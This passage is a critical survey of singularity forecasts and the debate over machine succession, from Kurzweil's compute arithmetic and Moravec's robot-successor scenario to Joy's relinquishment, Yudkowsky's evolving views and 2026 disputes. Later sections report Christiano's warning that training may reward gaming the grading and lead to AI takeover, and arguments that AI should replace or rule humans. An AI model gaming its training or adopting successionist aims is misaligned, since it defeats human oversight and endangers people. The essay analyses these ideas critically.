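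AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation from the book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000:

10^17 × 10^9 = 10^26 calculations per second.

Kurzweil estimated that ten billion human brains, at 10^16 each, also perform 10^26. So in the early 2030s the world would add as much computing power every year as all human brains together possess. He did not consider this a profound enough change to call the singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, and a year's spending would buy

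10^26 × 10^9 = 10^35 calculations per second,

or a billion times the human total. On the book's website, *The Singularity Is Near*, he set the date at 2045 because the machine intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

Kurzweil's own fitted curve reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 around 2049, slightly later than 2045. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10^24, which would make that year's total about 24 million times the human figure.

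The assumption that growth keeps speeding up makes a much bigger difference. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. Fitting them into fifteen years requires computing power per dollar to double every six months. If it kept doubling once a year, as Kurzweil said it was doing in 2005, thirty doublings from 2031 would take until 2061.

Past prices and past spending are the only inputs that were measured. The brain figure is an estimate, a hundred times Moravec's from 1998, and Kurzweil allowed that simulating every neuron in detail might need 10^19. On his curve, this higher figure would delay the billionfold threshold only from 2049 to about 2055, because growth is so fast by then.

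The threshold is Kurzweil's choice. AI Impacts found it unclear why the world should be transformed when the computing power added each year exceeds that of all human brains a billionfold, but not when the two are equal. The group also noted that Kurzweil compared one year's production of computers with the whole stock of brains. The mismatch matters little if computers last only a few years.

### People who merge with machines

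In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the book, Kurzweil fitted the singularity into a history of the universe. He divided this history into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
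5. The merger of human intelligence with technology, which begins with the singularity.
6. The spread of intelligence through the universe, until it organises matter and energy everywhere for computation.

Each epoch uses the results of the one before. Evolution produced brains, for example, and brains then produced technology much faster than evolution could. The scheme is an interpretation of history and adds no independent evidence for the date.

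Vinge treated joining people to computers as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, but Kurzweil made the merger central to the singularity. He expected billions of tiny robots to enter the brain through the capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay about the same while the machine part at least doubled every year, so the machine part would soon do nearly all the thinking. Kurzweil nevertheless insisted that civilization would remain human, because he defined humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. Almost any successor people build would count as human under that definition, so it offers little reassurance to someone who fears losing some other part of human life.

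Kurzweil also disagreed with Vinge about prediction. He found it difficult to see past the singularity but thought people could reason abstractly about what would follow, as Hanson had argued against Vinge. Kurzweil described longer lives, virtual worlds experienced from inside the nervous system, and machines that would revere their biological ancestors, though being able to reason abstractly about the future does not make these particular descriptions reliable.

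Kurzweil was less confident than Moravec about personal identity. He wrote that if someone scanned him while he slept and offered in the morning to dispose of his old body, he would object, because the copy would be somebody else. Yet he also argued that replacing his brain bit by bit would end in the same state as copying it and destroying the original, and that the body already replaces its own molecules constantly, leaving only the pattern. He left the puzzle unsolved in the essay.

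The extropians heard Kurzweil's case four years before the book appeared. He gave the keynote, "The Singularity Is Near", at their Extro-5 conference, held in San Jose on 15–17 June 2001. The Extropy Institute listed his website, KurzweilAI.net, among the sponsors. By 2020 the book had sold 255,000 copies and was in print in 17 languages.

### Milestones, brains and software

To show that acceleration is older than computers, Kurzweil charted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic, and got a nearly straight line. Critics objected that he had picked milestones to fit the trend. Kurzweil had tried to answer this objection in advance in the book by combining fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He also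 cited the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the listed events into 28 clusters that showed the same trend. Modis disagreed with Kurzweil's conclusion, arguing that growth follows S-curves and will slow down.

Using fifteen lists reduces the influence of one author's taste, but not of a bias that all the compilers share. People know recent history in more detail, so they tend to divide it more finely. The chart also favours a downward slope. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time between that event and the present, so gaps must shrink near the present whatever events are listed. On Kurzweil's chart, about two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the Web. Each gap is roughly half the time between its first event and the drawing of the chart. If that pattern continued exactly, infinitely many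 milestones would cluster around 2005, so the pattern does not help predict 2045 and is much weaker evidence than the price data.

Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. By 2005, researchers had modeled about two dozen of its several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions in detail within two decades, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year.

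Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves challenged this step in 2011, arguing that the brain becomes harder to understand as research goes deeper. Kurzweil's general answer to such doubts was that the brain is "not of infinite complexity". He also argued that its design cannot contain much more information than the genome. But a brain develops from a genome only with the help of cells, chemistry and years of experience, and a programmer would need to reproduce what these contribute.

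Finite complexity doesn't determine how long the work will take. If understanding grew with the logarithm of the data, doubling the database every year would add only a constant amount of understanding each year. AI Impacts made the related point that Kurzweil argued software would improve quickly but never compared its progress with that of hardware in years.

Engineers built capable AI without first working out how the brain operates. Kurzweil had described something like their method in 2001, when he suggested training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature. But he thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan. Allen and Greaves may therefore have been right about neuroscience but overestimated how much it would delay AI. The success of language models supports Kurzweil's general optimism about software, but not the argument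 on which he based his schedule.

### Scoring the predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, which readers can use to test Kurzweil's judgment. In 2010 he assessed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, together 86 per cent of the total. He rated 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

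Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited other judges. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details*, he split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. They made 531 ratings. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told the judges not to mark down trivial predictions or give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. Other volunteers, on the site Youtopia, also rated the statements and could choose which ones to judge. Armstrong reported both results in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

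In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gave the percentages.

| Year predicted | Judges | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% (his "entirely" and "essentially" correct) | 2% (12% partially correct) |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
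| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil and the others comes from how they interpreted the predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. In 2010 he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins. A reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something else, and Armstrong asked his judges to take that reader's point of view.

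The percentages also depend on how one divides the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but added that local roads would remain conventional. Armstrong's method counts these as two statements, and the second was easy to get right. Nobody collected comparable forecasts from ordinary well-informed people, so a score of 42 per cent does not show how much better Kurzweil did than they would have done.

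Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. For example, he expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make the caller seem present. Faster computers alone do not make people want such products or make them comfortable to wear. He also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, which was wrong for 2019 but came true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic. Kurzweil was better at forecasting the price of computing than what people would do with it, and forecasts of how the singularity will affect human life are of the second kind.

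### The dates since 2024

Kurzweil kept both of his main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to the summary by Penguin, the book's British publisher, he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and vastly outstrip it during the 2030s. He also predicts that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

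*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted an AI able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. In 2005 he made an easier prediction, that a computer would pass for a person in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and he bet on it. As of December 2026, about three years remain for the broader prediction to come true. Language models have made it look much more plausible than it did in 1999, but "everything" includes physical work in unfamiliar places, where robots are still far behind people.

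The meaning of the 2045 date is less clear. In 2005, Kurzweil used it for the year in which new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a later statement that people would multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by then, and Penguin's summary gives the increase as a millionfold. These later figures measure human enhancement rather than the output of computer factories, so they don't contradict the original one. But the figures cannot all come from the 2005 calculation, because a million and a billion are about ten years apart at one doubling a year, yet the date has stayed the same.

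## Welcome it, steer it or stop it: the dispute from 1989 to 2026

Kurzweil welcomed the singularity because he expected people to merge with the machines. Moravec was ready to welcome it even if the machines simply took over. In a 1987 passage that Wright (2026) quotes in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, he looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants," and critics have disputed the word "descendants" ever since.

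### Machines as children

In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt how the succession might happen. As Platt reported in *Superhumanism*, Moravec expected robots to do every job better than people by about 2040. A tax on fully automated companies would then support everyone from birth. Laws programmed into the companies would keep them honest and force any that grew dangerously large to split up. But one day a company would fail and leave its research division in space with nobody in charge. The abandoned machines would copy themselves, compete for matter and sunlight, evolve rapidly and eventually want the Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

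He refused to call this a demise. The robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children does. He also argued that a comet, an unstable sun or an incurable disease will eventually destroy humanity if it stays as it is. Even immortals would have to keep up with competitors and predators, he added in a passage that Hanson (2000) quoted in *Re: Moravec article available*, so "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". If people must turn into something else anyway, they lose less by being replaced.

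Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wished nobody harm. It makes more sense as an objection to ranking some kinds of being above others and accepting that the lower kinds will disappear.

The novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) responded more carefully in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*. He called it "a tonic book" but noticed that Moravec first calls a robot's signals of success and trouble "pleasure" and "pain", in quotation marks, then drops the marks and writes as if the robot felt them. Leithauser also suspected that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that a deathless person would no longer be human. He thought people can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across centuries because they share the characters' helplessness before death,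 and that much of this art would suffer in a world of immortals.

Moravec answered the second worry by asking Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and he promised better stories. He was evasive about the first, asking how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it seems conscious and claims to be. That is a good reason to treat such a robot kindly but a poor reason to leave it the world, because if robots turn out not to be conscious, nobody will be there to enjoy the better stories.

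In *Escape Velocity* (1996), the cultural critic Mark Dery reports asking Moravec about the people who would not make the journey. Moravec replied that they would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. He added that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and asked whether it mattered to Dery that the tyrannosaurs had failed. It doesn't matter much to Dery, but Moravec was judging the loss from the position of whoever survives it and ignoring how much it mattered to the tyrannosaurs. Survivors of any catastrophe could dismiss its victims in the same way.

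Moravec had been gentler with Platt. He said people who disliked progress would "get used to it", and nobody would force it on them, since each household could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot and later whether to upgrade it. But that choice covers only housework, and a family that never buys a robot still loses the Earth to the machines from the bankrupt company.

The comparison with children fails at the same point. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because parents die anyway, and the children do not kill them. In Moravec's story, the successors kill people who could have gone on living. He thought the machines would keep many human values because they would develop from human programming, as a child develops from its parents' genes. But in his scenario they go through a long competition in space that favours whatever helps a machine outwit its rivals. The machines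 do not begin as children either, since Moravec had described the first useful robots as "literal-minded slaves" in the abstract of *The Age of Robots* (1993).

His argument from comets and dying suns is better. It gives people a reason to want descendants who can live away from Earth, but no reason to let them take Earth as well.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Markoff (2000) described him as "an unlikely prophet" of restraint. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He came to believe much of what Kurzweil and Moravec were forecasting, and it horrified him.

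Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) and robotics. An engineered germ or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large installations, but the new technologies might require little more than knowledge, so small groups could use them. If humanity survived genetic engineering and nanotechnology, it would face robots more intelligent than itself. Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

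Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the danger and said he often defended him against people who thought such technologies impossible. He disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology comes from miniaturisation across thousands of projects with different aims, so there is no single programme to cancel. A ban on the whole field would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". It would also deny treatments to millions of sick people. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he added that abandoning technological progress would be "economic suicide".

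Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so operators could stop it multiplying. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with whatever escaped. He cited computer viruses as a precedent and put their damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.

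The computer virus example is less reassuring than Kurzweil thought. Programmers improved their defences by studying viruses that had already spread, which they could do because the infections seldom killed anyone. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, but that helps only if people survive the first outbreak and are still able to respond.

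Kurzweil also quoted, and agreed with, an argument by Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that nobody can keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad because each field depends on the others. This supports Kurzweil's case against broad bans, but it also makes narrow bans harder, since a permitted machine may be easy to turn into a forbidden one. The problem matters most for AI, because his examples of narrow relinquishment all concern things that replicate, and general intelligence has no comparable small part to leave out. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil conceded that no defence against a superhuman AI would be absolute.

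Michael Dertouzos, another MIT computer scientist, doubted that anyone could choose what to relinquish. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he remarked that people still cannot say whether cars have been good on balance, so they could hardly judge inventions that do not exist yet. But the harms of cars built up slowly, and governments could reduce them along the way, whereas Joy was thinking of inventions that might leave no chance to correct a mistake.

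Max More replied for the extropians in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no hope of policing every company and hidden group on Earth. He therefore called voluntary relinquishment "a utopian fantasy" and said that adding coercion would make it a "frightening dystopia". In 2005 Kurzweil likewise wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress in every field.

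More's nuclear example can be used against him. Treaties and inspections did not stop the bomb from spreading, but only nine states have it, and a partial success like that would help anyone who wanted time to prepare. A ban also needs less coercion when the work is harder to hide. A biology laboratory is easy to hide, but the most capable AI systems come from enormous data centres filled with chips that few companies can make, so inspectors would not have to watch everyone. As computing became cheaper, they would have to watch more people, and More's objection would regain its force.

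### The values built in

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, two years before Joy's essay, Bostrom had argued that the outcome would depend on the first superintelligence's goals. He rejected the idea that a clever enough machine would rebel and choose a worthier purpose, a tendency he thought was part of human psychology, if it existed at all. He accepted that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. Unless its makers made a serious mistake, he argued, a superintelligence would have their values and would keep the most basic ones.

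Bostrom concluded that the long-term future could follow one of a few paths. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to rearrange matter to suit its values, so history would settle into whatever state best satisfied the values that came to dominate at the start. On this view, whether the singularity comes in 2030 or 2045 matters much less than which values the machine's makers give it, and they may get only one chance to choose them.

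Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, took almost the opposite position in the same discussion. He could not work out what the ultimate good was, but he reasoned that more intelligent minds would be better at discovering it and more likely to act on it, so the best thing anyone could do meanwhile was to create them. He admitted that he was more loyal to the singularity than to humanity: "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He also thought it "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, because a machine told to serve humans might come to interpret "serve" or "humans" in a way nobody intended.

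The argument assumes that moral questions have true answers, and that any sufficiently intelligent mind will find and obey them. Yudkowsky recognised this, and wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was instead a product of evolution.

He also believed that the singularity was bound to happen to every species that did not destroy itself first, including humanity. Vinge felt a strong emotional pull towards all this and took the feeling as a reason to be careful. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired "Good Thing" with "Inevitable Tide of Time", and that the pairing persuades people whether or not the claims are true, though he added that sometimes they are. The danger is that people who think something will happen regardless rarely ask whether it is good, and people who think it is good rarely look for ways to prevent it. Moravec relied on the same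 pairing when he told Platt that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the creation of a self-improving AI. Over the next few years he stopped assuming that intelligence leads to goodness, and came to see his earlier reasoning as a grave mistake. The institute began working on how to design an AI that would have benevolent goals and keep them as it rewrote itself.

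Yudkowsky's later writing explains why he thought this so difficult. Suppose a mind has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the wish to avoid repetition. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Becoming more intelligent would not make it correct the omission, because it would see nothing wrong, and if it became more powerful it could fill more of the universe with the same experience. People who expect a successor's world to be wonderful in ways they cannot imagine have to explain why it would not be dull.

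He came to doubt that anyone would solve the problem in time. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs and said states should be willing to enforce it by military means. He had first welcomed the singularity, then sought to steer it, and now wanted to stop it, and he accepted the coercion More had warned about.

Those who want to steer face another difficulty. Bostrom expected the winning values to be ones held by many of the most influential people at the time. He may well be right, but everyone else can reasonably find that alarming. Defenders of machine succession object that tying a superior mind to present human values would preserve present human errors. The boredom example does not fully answer them, because although it shows that a mind can lose something precious by departing from human values, people have also gained a great deal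 by revising theirs.

### Religious longing and eugenic ancestry

Some critics thought the whole discussion expressed a wish to escape. Dery called this "a theology of the ejector seat", and Lovink (1996) applied the phrase to Vinge, Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler when interviewing him in *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism*. Dery objected on political grounds. He thought people who pin their hopes on "a millennial blastoff" have less reason to attend to poverty and pollution on Earth, and leave the future to corporations in the meantime.

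Transhumanists and their friends had noticed the resemblance themselves. More wrote in 1998 that the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world. The novelist David Brin, who still expected a singularity, grouped the idea with Marxism, Freudianism and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s, each of which had promised to transform humanity through knowledge. Vinge suspected that he had entered the field hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". Moravec, who grew up Catholic and became an atheist, told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians.

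None of this shows that the forecasts are false, since people can hope for something that will really happen. But it is a reason to look hardest at the steps with strong hope but little evidence behind them, such as Moravec's confident prediction that superintelligent machines would take the trouble to resurrect their ancestors.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that seven related movements descend from the eugenics of the twentieth century. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and four others, including effective altruism and longtermism. They also argued that these movements share people, money and ideas, and that they drive the race to build an AI able to do anything. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, fits their account well because he was also president of the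 British Eugenics Society.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of the charge in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the charge lumps together people with very different politics, including socialists and liberals who want enhancement to be available to everyone. Transhumanists can add that they defend a person's right to change his own body, whereas eugenicists had governments sterilise people against their will. That is a fair defence of someone who wants a longer life, but it does little to defend Moravec, because the machine successors he envisioned would inherit the Earth from people who never agreed to it.

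Gebru and Torres also made an argument that does not depend on transhumanism's history or on Huxley's record. They said engineers should build machines with defined jobs, which they can test, rather than a machine that is supposed to do everything, which nobody can test.

### Hope and alarm in 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had begun, and that it felt less strange than one might expect because people soon take each new wonder for granted. He added that an exponential curve looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. His account combines Kurzweil's smooth curve with Vinge's soft takeoff, but gives no date such as 2045. He wanted developers first to make AI pursue what people want in the long run, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that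 no person, company or country controls too much of it.

The order of these steps is awkward, since on his account the takeoff had already begun and the first problem was still unsolved. The gentleness so far is also weak evidence, because however smoothly machines improve, people could lose control of them at any point.

The case for succession has also become more prominent. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir", even if humanity goes extinct. Torres considers the term too narrow, because many people in Silicon Valley reject it but still want posthumans to take over, provided they themselves are transformed into those posthumans. This distinction is useful because it separates Kurzweil's hope from the part of Moravec's that needs no human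 survivors. Torres's claim that most "TESCREALists" want posthuman rule is less convincing. It is partly true by definition, because Torres also defines a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts the dominant Silicon Valley worldview.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reports that Dan Faggella believes people are morally obliged to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro disagrees but finds the case compelling, because no law of physics requires humans always to be superior to machines. That is true, but it shows only that machines can surpass people. Faggella must also show that the more capable being has the better right to exist, which few people would accept as a rule among humans. Moravec at least offered the bond between parent and child as a reason for humans to give way.

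In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found this terrifying. Musk did not say in the post what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. His metaphor is still harsher than Moravec's comparison of machines to children, since children may stay in contact with their parents.

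Moravec had been publicly silent for almost two decades, as Gwern (2026) noted in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, before he gave an interview in 2026, at 77. According to a summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he still regards the replacement of humans by machines as a natural succession of generations and sees no evil in it, though he concedes that the children could turn on their parents in an Oedipal conflict. He also admitted that he was wrong to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that people program, whereas neural networks develop their abilities from data, so people are even less able to constrain them.

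This admission damages his older case more than he acknowledges. In 1995 he assured Platt that household robots would love their owners "because that's how it's programmed", and he relied on programmed laws to keep the companies in order. Without that programming, he loses much of his reason for calling the successors a continuation of humanity. He could reply that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is more like upbringing than programming, but a model can learn what people value without coming to value it.

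Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, is worried about that difference. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported that he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Training rewards a model for high scores, which it can earn by gaming the grading as well as by helping people. This changes Bostrom's 1998 argument, because on Christiano's account nobody has to choose park benches as the goal. Ordinary training may produce a machine whose real aim differs from the one its makers intended. The three-year estimate is his own judgment, and the mechanism would be just as dangerous if a takeover were ten years away.

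In the same month, AI leaders argued over whether people should ever hand decisions to a superintelligence. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

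The view Axios attributed to the employees resembles Yudkowsky's 1998 view that better minds will make better decisions. It is much milder, because it does not require people to accept their own extermination. But neither view accounts for the possibility that a mind may be better at working out how to get what it wants without wanting what people want.

Amodei rejected the description of his position, Newsweek (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

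Joy's essay contains an objection to relying on that distinction. He quoted a passage, which he found in Kurzweil's 1999 book, in which Kaczynski argued that people would never deliberately hand power to machines but might drift into depending on them. As problems grew more complex, people would let machines make more of the decisions because the machines' decisions were better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Driving a car is clearly a task, but drafting a national budget or choosing which patients to treat first is harder to classify. A country could hand over many such jobs, one at a time, without ever voting on who should govern it.
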